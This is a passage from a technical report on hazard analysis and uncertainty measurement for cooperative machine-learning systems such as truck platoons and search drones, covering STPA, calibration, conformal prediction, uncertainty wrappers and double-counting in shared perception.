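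Real analyses are much larger. *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016) covers a module that a Swedish university was building for a research car and a truck in a cooperative driving competition. The researchers defined seven hazards and nine control loops, and two workshops produced a list of 98 unsafe commands. In one of these commands, the supervisory software switched on cooperative cruise control without telling it which vehicle to follow. Drawing the control loops also exposed design flaws, which the developers fixed as they went along.

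The search for causes was the hardest part. Oscarsson and colleagues describe brainstorming until nobody could think of any more, so the completeness of the search depended on who took part. This is a serious limit for learned components. A team can easily list "the detector misses a motorcycle" as a cause, but engineers need to know which motorcycles it misses and in what conditions.

### Looking for conditions that expose a limit

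ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), distinguishes a function's insufficiency from the triggering condition that exposes it (ISO, 2022). If a camera detector misses a white trailer against a low sun, the insufficiency is the detector's dependence on contrast, and the triggering condition is the low sun. To find such pairs before deployment, engineers go through weather, light, road layouts and other people's behaviour, including foreseeable misuse of the system, and consider which would expose a limit in each function.

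Cooperation can also create a triggering condition. At a gap of 6.7 metres, the trailer ahead fills much of the camera's view, and recordings of ordinary driving probably contain few such images. Polinori and colleagues list a similar hazard for human drivers, in which the following driver cannot see past the truck in front. Their remedies include a live video feed from the lead truck, which makes the following driver more dependent on the radio link.

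This approach suits learned components best because it can find hazards that arise without a fault. Its weakness is that engineers think in terms such as "low sun", while the network responds to patterns of pixels that may not match any such term. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call this mismatch a "semantic gap" and expect that for many complex systems only repeated testing and revision of the requirements will close it.

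### Hazards that come with cooperation

Some hazards, such as stale data, arise only when machines depend on each other. A message describes conditions at the time the sender measured them, and a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds. Stale data can be more dangerous than lost data, because a receiver can detect a missing message but can't tell an old position from a new one unless the message has a reliable timestamp. Pezzano and colleagues treated lost and incorrect path data as separate hazards for driverless following vehicles and concluded that the radio link would need to meet ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level.

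Members of a team can also disagree, even about who is in control. In one of ENSEMBLE's cases, the operator of a following truck is told that the platoon is engaged before the automation has taken over, so for a moment nobody may be driving. In another, a display shows the platoon as inactive when it is active.

Trucks can also differ physically. Polinori and colleagues list unequal tyre wear among the hazards that they could not reduce to an acceptable level. ENSEMBLE's engineers assumed that every truck could brake at 5 m/s² or more. If the middle truck manages only 5 m/s² while the front truck brakes at 6 m/s², the formula gives a loss of 8.2 metres even with no delay, which is more than the whole gap. Polinori and colleagues suggest putting the truck with the best brakes last, but this works only while the platoon knows the current state of every truck's brakes and tyres.

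Joining a platoon is hazardous because a truck that reports the wrong load or braking strength can cause the others to set too short a gap. Hazards also arise when a vehicle leaves a team. Giacomossi and colleagues point out that in many existing designs a faulty drone makes an emergency landing on its own and the others never learn that its part of the search area is uncovered. Designs that reassign its work usually assume that the faulty drone can still run the software that negotiates the handover.

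Mixed software versions are harder to analyse on paper, and Polinori and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that every truck in a platoon has the same level of automation. Suppose an update lets one truck report motorcycles as a separate type of object, and a truck with the older version discards types it doesn't recognise. The older version would ignore those reports, even though both versions may have passed all their own tests. If five manufacturers each had three versions on the road, there would be 105 pairs of different versions to test together.

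A group can also behave in ways that nobody programmed. If the front vehicle slows by 2 km/h and each vehicle behind slows by 20% more than the one ahead, the tenth vehicle slows by about 10 km/h. Engineers call this string instability. A test with only one follower would show a response only slightly too strong. Drones that each steer away from their nearest neighbour can also push one another out of the search area.

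### What the published analyses found

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) applies STPA to a fully automated car and is a useful comparison with the analyses of teams.

| Analysis | System | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscarsson and colleagues | Cooperative driving module | STPA | 7 hazards, 98 unsafe commands |
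| Abdulkhaleq and colleagues | One fully automated car | STPA | 176 hazards, 27 unsafe commands, 129 unsafe scenarios |
| Polinori and colleagues | Two concept platoons with drivers | ISO 26262 ratings, SOTIF, fault trees | Hazard list numbered up to 57; 8 still had an undesirable rating after mitigation |
| Pezzano and colleagues | ENSEMBLE's two platooning functions | Guide words, ISO 26262 ratings | 43 and 208 cases |
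| Giacomossi and colleagues | Search drones | Functional hazard assessment | 5 critical hazards, 5 functions |

The counts are weak evidence of which system is more dangerous or which analysis is more thorough. Oscarsson and colleagues count "inadequate distance to frontal vehicle" as one hazard, where another team might list a dozen. Using the same method, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found 25 times as many hazards as Oscarsson and colleagues, but fewer than a third as many unsafe commands.

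The ratings also need care. Oscarsson and colleagues rated almost all their constraints ASIL D, which left developers with little guidance on what to fix first. In Polinori and colleagues' detailed table, the hazard of a driver taking risks to stay in the platoon drops from ASIL B to QM, although its severity, exposure and controllability classes do not change. An evasive manoeuvre by the lead driver has a final rating of ASIL B in their summary but QM in the detailed table. Because manufacturers keep their designs private, they also had to analyse platoons that nobody had built, filling in the details from their own judgement.

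Analysts often take hazards from earlier lists. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers a flight test of an aircraft with a neural-network controller. Three of its six hazards were based on earlier work on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and one was based on the requirements for an automatic collision-avoidance system. The other two were new and came from the flight's purpose, which was to collect data.

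Few studies compare the methods directly. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA scored on average 12% higher for effectiveness than those who used FMEA and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group, and fault trees were the most efficient method. The experiment concerned safety-critical software in general, so it is only indirect evidence for teams of machines that use machine learning. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses all three methods and says in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that STPA "may be better able" to reveal dangerous interactions.

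Combining methods is sensible because each starts its analysis from a different point. *Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis* (2023) describes a tool that links fault trees, FMEA and event trees for a platoon. An event tree traces one event forward through its possible outcomes.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can test combinations of conditions that people in a workshop might miss. Search-based testing, which Adigun and colleagues used on their simulated robot arm, would also suit the platoon. To look for hazards to the middle truck, the program could vary message delay, each truck's braking strength, rain and the moment when a car cuts in. It would keep the runs with the smallest gaps between the trucks, change them slightly and run them again.

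The formula for the remaining gap shows why this helps. A delay of 100 milliseconds shortens the gap by 2.2 metres. If the front truck brakes at 5.5 m/s² and the middle truck at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 4.5 metres. The 6.7-metre gap is enough for either disturbance alone, but the two together use it up. An engineer who tested one disturbance at a time would pass the truck, whereas a search that favours smaller gaps would soon find the combination.

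A search still tests only the conditions that someone chose to vary. Its results also depend on the simulator. A detector may fail in simulation because the artificial images differ from real camera images, or it may succeed in simulation and fail on the road. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that tests generated from a specification miss whatever the specification leaves out. They also want the pass or fail criteria to reflect the severity of failures as well as their number. A search that counts hitting a traffic cone and hitting a pedestrian as one failure each could use all its test runs on collisions with cones.

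### People in the team, and language models at the desk

Most of these teams include people, such as the platoon's lead driver and the drone operator. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose analysing the exchanges between people and machines at the design stage. ("Left shifting" means moving work earlier in a project.) The analyst draws the person's and the machine's activities side by side and marks each point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst considers how the machine's output could fail, for example by being wrong too often or by changing a great deal after a small change in the input. The analyst also considers whether the person will use the output as its designers intended, then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

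Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. One failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. If this happens often, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. Possible causes include unusual input data and an algorithm that keeps changing its recommendation. A search operator could face the same problem if a possible find kept appearing and disappearing on the screen as the detector's score moved above and below its threshold. Larwood and colleagues report no trial with engineers, so it is not yet known whether the method finds hazards that other methods miss.

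*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboULM, a tool that uses a language model to help engineers analyze uncertainties in robots. Sixteen practitioners tested it, four from each of four robot projects, one of which involved a fleet of mobile robots. The engineer gives the tool the robot's requirements and asks about a possible uncertainty. The model generates an answer under 12 headings, such as whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic and whether its effects spread to other components. The engineer can then score each part of the answer, supply an example from experience or suggest a better category, and the model generates a revised answer.

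Each participant had 40 minutes to explore at least five questions. On a five-point scale, they rated the tool an average of 3.75 for usefulness and 3.88 for ease of understanding. The fleet engineers were the most positive, with a median of 4.5 on both. Participants rated the model's answers 3.56, and their main complaint was that the model often wrote a new answer instead of improving the old one. Some also found it hard to choose the right category, and participants suggested a short list of uncertainties to pick from.

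These ratings show that engineers liked working with the tool, but not that it helped them find more real uncertainties, because the study had no comparison group and did not check the answers against a known list. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer model might well resolve some of the complaints. Troubitsyna and colleagues welcome AI as an additional tool in safety analysis but warn against relying on it blindly. The danger is greatest when a fluent answer discourages the engineer from looking for hazards the model missed.

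### The list is never complete

No combination of methods can show that engineers have found every hazard. Troubitsyna and colleagues accept that "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has thought of, are unavoidable in the real world, and warn that ignorance can produce unjustified confidence. A hazard list with hundreds of entries may add to that confidence. Engineers therefore need to protect against hazards that are not on the list.

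*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US Department of Transportation paper written with NASA, recommends limiting machines to simpler surroundings to make failures less likely. A train on its own guideway meets few surprises, a vehicle on a motorway meets more, and one on a city street meets the most. An aircraft might fly only the routes on which its developers have collected training data. This is probably the strongest of the approaches, because it removes some hazards that nobody has listed as well as known ones. It also makes the machines less useful, and surprises such as an overturned trailer can still occur.

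Monitoring during operation can catch a hazard that nobody identified beforehand if the hazard affects something the monitor measures. For example, a truck that brakes when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead will do so whatever the cause. But a distance monitor on a search drone would not show that the drone's detector had missed a person.

Engineers can also learn from incidents. Polinori and colleagues describe a loop in which road tests reveal an unexpected unsafe scenario, engineers add it to the known ones and change the design, and the tests begin again. This works only after somebody has encountered the hazard, so near misses are worth recording as carefully as crashes. In a platoon of several brands, companies also have to share what they learn. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider such sharing desirable but difficult, and note that companies tend to treat their training data as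 a competitive advantage. A manufacturer that discovers its detector misses overturned trailers can retrain its own trucks, but the truck behind them in the platoon may come from a competitor that doesn't know about the problem.

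## How can the uncertainty of a machine-learning component be measured?

A camera-based detector gives a score to each object it reports. The score is the output of the network's last layer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores of correct labels on the training images, and can keep raising them after the network labels those images correctly. It doesn't ensure that the scores match how often the labels are correct. If a truck's detector labels a shape in the next lane a motorcycle with a score of 0.95, the probability that a motorcycle is there may not be 95%.

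The scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a common type of network almost always gave high scores to inputs far from its training data. A detector might therefore label an overturned trailer as a bridge with a score of 0.99. Engineers use separate monitors to spot such inputs during operation. The detector also scores only the objects it reports. If it overlooks a motorcycle, no low score warns anyone, so engineers have to run the detector on labelled images and count the misses.

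### Checking the scores

A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. An engineer can check this on labelled images the developers kept out of training. In this invented example, the detector reports 1,000 objects, and the engineer sorts them into three groups by score.

| Score | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
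|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 0.95 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of detections in group m, N is the total number of detections, acc_m is the share of the group's detections that are correct and conf_m is their average score. The example gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08. Most of the error comes from overconfidence in the top group, whose detections a planner is most likely to act on. An engineer can correct the overconfidence by replacing each score with the share of correct detections in its group.

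Scores can have a low ECE and still not show which detections to doubt. If the detector gave every object a score of 0.78, its ECE would be zero, because 780 of the 1,000 detections are correct, but every detection would look equally reliable. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), penalises both this fault and poor calibration, and lower is better. It is 0.172 for the constant score, 0.171 for the original scores and 0.164 for the corrected ones, so by this measure the original scores were hardly better than a constant.

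Both measures are averages over the test images, so a detector can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident in fog if it is underconfident in sunshine.

### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also train several networks for the same task, each from different random starting weights, and compare their outputs. This group of networks is an ensemble. Where training images are plentiful, they pull all the networks towards the same answer. Where images are scarce, the networks tend to end up with different answers, so the spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With K networks and C classes, where p_c^(k) is the probability that network k gives to class c, the spread is

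U_E = (1/C) × Σ_c Var_k[p_c^(k)]

Aleatoric uncertainty appears within each network's own output. A standard measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Averaging it over the networks gives

U_A = (1/K) × Σ_k H(p^(k))

The table shows four networks that judge whether a patch of road holds a vehicle.

| | Half-hidden car in spray | Unfamiliar object |
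|---|---|---|
| Probability of a vehicle, by network | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread between networks (U_E) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average entropy (U_A) | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The average probability is the same in both cases, but more training images would help only with the unfamiliar object.

Dropout sampling gets several answers from a single trained network. Many developers switch off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. If they keep switching units off at random when the network is in use, each run gives a slightly different answer, and 20 runs serve as an ensemble of 20. This takes less computing than training 20 networks, but the vehicle still has to compute all 20 runs. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*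 (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) objects to ensembles, and to the Bayesian networks that dropout sampling approximates, because they take a lot of computing to run and their estimates carry no statistical guarantee.

Networks trained on the same images lack the same examples. If none of those images shows an overturned trailer, all the networks may classify one as empty road with high scores, and the spread between their scores will be close to zero. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, although disagreement is good evidence of one.

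### Hyper-V2X: uncertainty in a shared map

*Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) applies the idea to cooperative perception. Several cars share features from their camera images, and a network fuses the features into an overhead map of the road that marks which cells contain a vehicle. A hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, produces a range of plausible weights for the last stage of the mapping network. The software draws ten sets of weights from that range and makes ten maps from the same fused features. The extra computation is small because only the last stage has to run ten times.

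The tests used OPV2V, a simulated dataset of 73 driving scenarios, each with two to seven connected cars. Jagtap and colleagues scored the maps by vehicle overlap, the area where predicted and true vehicles coincide divided by the total area they cover. Hyper-V2X reached 61.4%, compared with 60.4% for the cooperative network it extends and 37.7% for a car on its own. The baseline for uncertainty was dropout sampling with 20 runs.

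| Method | Vehicle overlap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V2X | 61.4% | 0.0140 | 0.1618 |
| Dropout, 10% of units off | 60.4% | 0.0168 | 0.1424 |
| Dropout, 50% of units off | 59.4% | 0.0173 | 0.1460 |
| Dropout, 70% of units off | 57.3% | 0.0179 | 0.1624 |

Jagtap and colleagues write that Hyper-V2X does better on every uncertainty measure, but their results don't support this. Its ECE is lower by about 0.003 to 0.004, but its Brier score is worse than that of dropout at every setting except 70%, and its negative log-likelihood follows the same pattern. They did not compare it with an ensemble of separately trained networks.

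Their separation of the two kinds of uncertainty is also doubtful. They measure the aleatoric part with the entropy of the *averaged* prediction, which in the four-network example is 0.69 for both the car in spray and the unfamiliar object. This entropy therefore includes disagreement between the networks as well as ambiguity in the image, which may partly explain why both of their uncertainty maps are brightest along the edges of vehicles.

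Compressing the shared features from 524 to 8 kilobytes lowered vehicle overlap only to 59.5%. In the illustrated scene, some vehicles disappeared from the map, and the estimated uncertainty rose where they had been. An estimate that does this reliably could help cars choose what to transmit.

### SPROUT: rejecting doubtful outputs

A system that measures the uncertainty of an output can reject it if the uncertainty is too high. Khokhar and colleagues built SPROUT, software that wraps around a classifier without access to its internals. It computes several uncertainty measures from a set of nine, including the classifier's highest score, the entropy of its scores and its agreement with other classifiers. A small additional model, trained on classifiers' errors on other datasets, combines the measures and accepts or rejects the output.

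Tests of SPROUT on 31 tabular datasets and four image datasets compared each classifier with and without it. The image network AlexNet mislabelled 16.7% of a set of food photographs. With SPROUT, undetected wrong labels fell to 3.3% of all outputs, a cut of about 80%. On network traffic data, a simple classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time, and SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its outputs and let no errors through. SPROUT removed only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and facial expressions.

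None of the image datasets consists of road scenes. The study also does not compare SPROUT with the simplest alternative, rejecting any output whose own score is below a threshold, so it is unclear how much the other measures add. In the image version, agreement with other neural networks accounts for almost 60% of the measures' combined importance. SPROUT is therefore largely an ensemble when it handles images, and like other ensembles, it probably misses errors that all the networks make.

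SPROUT also made image classification about five times slower. On the same hardware, a classifier that processes 30 frames a second would drop to about six, and a truck at 80 km/h would travel almost four metres between results. SPROUT cannot reject a missed pedestrian either, because a miss produces no output.

### Conformal prediction

A method that estimates uncertainty may itself be wrong. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that if engineers train a second model to predict the first one's errors, the second model may be unreliable too. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by measuring how a trained model performs on new examples. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set is larger when the model is less certain.

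1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use in training, and choose an error rate α that they will accept, such as 0.05.
2. For each example i, they compute s_i = 1 − (the model's score for the correct label). This is large when the model gave the correct label a low score.
3. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This value is q.
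4. For a new image, the software outputs every label whose score is at least 1 − q.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest value. If q is 0.8, the set includes every label that scores at least 0.2. A clear image that scores 0.97 as a truck gives {truck}. A blurred shape that scores 0.55 as a car, 0.30 as a motorcycle and 0.15 as a road sign gives {car, motorcycle}, so a cautious planner can leave enough room for either.

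ANITI (2024), an AI institute in Toulouse, writes the guarantee as

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α

where X_new is the new input, Y_new its true label and C(X_new) the set. The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its own value of s is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It therefore falls among the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time. The argument needs no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one, which simply produces large sets.

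Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over all inputs, which is why MAPIE, a software library for the method, describes it as "marginal" coverage. If a truck takes 90% of its images in dry daylight and 10% in night rain, it can meet a 95% guarantee with prediction sets that contain the true label for 97% of the daylight images but only 77% of the night-rain images. Engineers can run the procedure separately for night rain, but this requires enough labelled examples from those conditions.

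The coverage is also averaged over possible choices of the calibration examples. With only 19 examples, a prediction set still has 95% coverage on average, but about one calibration in seven would give less than 90%. The procedure requires at least 999 examples for an error rate of α = 0.001, and about 10 million for an error rate of one in 10 million.

The coverage guarantee does not hold if the data change after calibration. If a haulier calibrates a detector in summer, its prediction sets have no guaranteed coverage in snow, and they may stay small while containing the correct answer less often.

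### What an error-free test supports

Test results can also give an upper limit on an error rate. If a component's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a component completes 3,000 trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. A component with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be above 1 in 1,000, but it could be much lower. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without an error.

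When errors do occur, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. A single error in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630. According to *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), this bound is valid for every sample size, whereas the more compact Wilson interval can be too narrow in small samples.

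The trials must be independent, which video frames are not. A 100-second video at 30 frames a second has 3,000 frames. If those frames show only 30 different vehicles, and the detector tends to either detect or miss a vehicle in every frame where it appears, the test is closer to 30 trials, and the limit is nearly 1 in 10.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how other weaknesses in the evidence reduce the number of errors a component can make and still pass its test. In their example, a component must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs in Germany, at 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. But the car might be used outside the intended conditions, for instance across the French border, where they assume the component always fails. If this happens 0.05%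 of the time, the test has to support a limit of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. Wrong labels in the test data have a larger effect. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, and each wrong label may hide a miss, the test must record fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149, even if the car is never used outside Germany.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A single limit for all conditions is too strict in good weather and too lenient in bad. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes software that surrounds a learned component and estimates the uncertainty of each output from the conditions at the time, without needing access to the component's internals.

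To build an uncertainty wrapper, engineers list conditions that affect the component's input, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each. They run the component on labelled data and fit a decision tree that uses these conditions to group situations with similar error rates. They then count the errors in each group on fresh labelled data and calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate, usually with a Clopper–Pearson bound. In operation, the wrapper uses sensor readings to identify the current group and attaches that group's limit to the component's output. It can also include the probability that the vehicle is outside the conditions the component was built for.

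Suppose a truck's detector misses none of 3,000 vehicles in dry daylight and six of 300 in night rain. At 95% confidence, the wrapper would report an uncertainty of 0.1% for dry daylight and about 3.9% for night rain. The night-rain figure is nearly twice the observed miss rate of 2% because 300 trials are too few to rule out a true rate well above 2%.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests a wrapper that estimates a neural network's uncertainty. The network classified photographs of German traffic signs with simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects, and each sign appeared in ten successive images. It mislabelled 7.89% of single images, and a majority vote over the images so far cut this to 3.69% by the tenth. Errors in successive images were not independent, because the same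 haze or dirt degrades every image of a sign. Estimates that multiplied the error probabilities as if they were independent, which would make ten errors in a row occur about once in 100 billion signs, were therefore badly overconfident. A wrapper that took account of the earlier images showed no measurable overconfidence. Its lowest uncertainty estimate, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, applied to 65.9% of cases.

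Even this figure may be too low, because the calculation of the limits treats the calibration images as independent trials, which they are not. The images came from 392 original series, and Groß and colleagues reused each one 28 times with different simulated defects.

The choice of groups matters most. Splitting the data into many groups leaves fewer trials in each, which raises the limit on the error rate. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 trials per group, and at their confidence level the limit for a group of 200 can't be below 3.4%, even with no errors. Using only a few broad groups hides differences within them. If the 300 vehicles in night rain were 150 lorries and 150 motorcycles, and all six misses were motorcycles, the limit for motorcycles alone would be about 7.8%, twice the figure that the wrapper reports. Nobody would notice this unless the type of vehicle had been recorded.

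A smaller problem is that the uncertainty can jump when a slight change moves a situation into another group. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tried five ways of smoothing the jumps, and random forests, which average many decision trees, looked the most promising. All five were harder to interpret and slower than a single tree.

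In a platoon, a usable estimate can allow a shorter gap between vehicles. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) simulates a following vehicle that estimates how much grip the road gives the vehicle ahead. Without an estimate, the follower has to assume the best possible grip, because the vehicle ahead could then stop in the shortest distance, and the average safe gap at 60 to 80 km/h is 14.67 metres. With an estimate whose uncertainty changes with the situation, the gap shrinks to 10.36 metres. With one fixed uncertainty for all situations, it is 13.73 metres.

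This simulation assumed that errors followed a bell curve instead of using a real learned component. It allowed a one in 100,000 chance that the grip was higher than estimated, or one in a million when no driver was supervising. By the 3/n rule, about three million error-free trials would be needed to support the stricter figure for just one group of situations.

### CUBICS: estimates that grow with field data

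Developers can't collect that many trials for every situation before they release a vehicle. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method that starts with little or no evidence and updates the estimate for each situation as data arrive from operation. The component can run in "shadow mode", where its outputs have no effect on the vehicle. For a situation with r correct detections and s misses, the method computes

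b = r / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

E = b + a × u

In this formula, b is the belief that the component works, u is the remaining uncertainty, E is the expected success rate, and a is a starting assumption, usually 0.5, that has less influence as evidence accumulates. If the vehicle's sensors leave doubt about the situation, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

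Herd and colleagues applied it to YOLOv12, an object detector they trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. They compared the results with a single estimate for all conditions. The table gives the results for people in the 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | People | Expected share detected (E) | Uncertainty (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
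| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The single estimate hides the detector's poor result in fog, where it found only five of 22 people. Herd and colleagues class fog as a situation where performance looks adequate but data are scarce, which seems too generous. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for five out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall 65%, so the detector is probably weak in fog. This conclusion would not hold if most of the 22 people stood together in one or two images.

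The expected rate is also less cautious than a wrapper's upper limit on errors. The validation images contain one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, yet CUBICS gives an expected success rate of 0.33 because it still relies mostly on the starting assumption of 0.5. The high uncertainty of 0.67 is a warning, but a planner that used only the expected rate would rely on a detector that had never succeeded in those conditions.

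Misidentifying the weather can also be dangerous. Herd and colleagues imitated a faulty weather sensor by moving evidence from clear days into the fog group, which made the estimate for fog more favorable. A small amount of misplaced evidence was enough because the fog group had so little of its own.

So far the evidence for CUBICS comes from labelled images and a simulation of 5,000 cycles, not from field data. In the simulation, the method recovered error rates that the researchers had set. On the road, a missed person leaves no record unless another sensor or vehicle or a human reviewer establishes that the person was there. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and most would have few observations or none.

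CUBICS gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so its estimates can lag behind a component whose performance changes. If a manufacturer retrains the detector on more images of fog, thousands of results from the old version will pull the estimates towards the old error rates until engineers discard those results.

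## What happens to uncertainty when vehicles share what they perceive?

An uncertainty estimate for one car's detector covers only what that car perceives with its own sensors. A car that receives a detection from another car has to allow for other errors too. The sender may have misjudged its own position, the message may be old, and the receiver may already have used the same evidence. If the receiver's software ignores these possibilities, its estimates can look more certain while they become less accurate.

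### What the vehicles send

Engineers call the combining of data from several sources fusion. They distinguish three schemes by what the vehicles transmit.

| Scheme | What the sender transmits | What the receiver does | Errors that can reach the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw sensor data, such as points from a lidar (a laser scanner) | Adds them to its own data and runs its detector on the result | Sensor faults, misaligned data |
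| Intermediate fusion | Learned features, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to a detection | Merges them with its own features and completes the detection | Misaligned features, details that the sender's network discarded |
| Late fusion | A list of detected objects | Matches them with its own objects and merges the pairs | The sender's missed, false and misplaced objects |

Suppose two cars each receive four lidar points from a distant cyclist, and their detectors need about eight to recognise a cyclist. With early fusion, the cars share raw points, so the receiver has eight and can find the cyclist. With late fusion, they share only finished detections, and the cyclist is missing from both cars' lists. Gammelli and colleagues rank finished detections as needing the least bandwidth and being the least useful for correcting a sender's errors.

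All three schemes depend on the sender's pose (its position and heading), which the receiver needs to place the sender's data in its own view of the scene. If the heading is wrong by 0.6 degrees, an object 50 metres from the sender appears about half a metre out of place, which is most of a pedestrian's width.

Late fusion seems to suffer most from pose errors. *CauseCollab* (2026) compares it with a feature-sharing method on the simulated OPV2V dataset, using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a method finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half. As the standard deviation of the pose error rose from 0 to 0.4, late fusion's score fell from 0.943 to 0.563, while the feature-sharing method's fell only from 0.975 to 0.916. When a 30% overlap was enough, late fusion still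 scored 0.830 at the highest error, so it was mostly finding the vehicles but putting them in slightly wrong places.

*NegoCollab* (2025) reports the same sensitivity, but in its tests late fusion generally did better than feature sharing when poses were exact. One reason is that features from different networks are hard to combine, while object lists look alike whichever network produced them. Both papers compare late fusion with a method of their own, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

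### Counting the same evidence twice

Two cars each report how far along the road a stopped van is, with a variance of 1 square metre (a standard deviation of 1 metre). If their errors are independent, averaging the reports gives a variance of

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1 × 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Now suppose that neither car has seen the van, and both are relaying one measurement from the same roadside camera. The two reports are identical, so averaging them leaves the variance at 1. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, uses this case to explain why a fused variance of 0.5 would be unjustified. If the reports' errors have correlation ρ, the true variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2.

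The mistake makes safety margins too small, because planners use the variance to set them. A planner that keeps three standard deviations from the van's estimated position would leave 2.1 metres instead of 3. If the errors are normally distributed, the van's true position would fall outside the margin 3.4% of the time instead of 0.27%.

Repeated exchanges make it worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes circular reasoning between connected robots that keep sending each other their estimates. Suppose two cars start with independent measurements of the van and exchange estimates ten times a second, treating each one as new evidence. After the first exchange, both hold the average, with a true variance of 0.5. Every later exchange halves the calculated variance again, although neither car has measured the van again. After one second, the calculated standard deviation is 3 centimetres, while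 the true figure is still 71. A new measurement with a variance of 1 would then get about a thousandth of the weight, so if the van drove off, the cars would be slow to correct their estimate.

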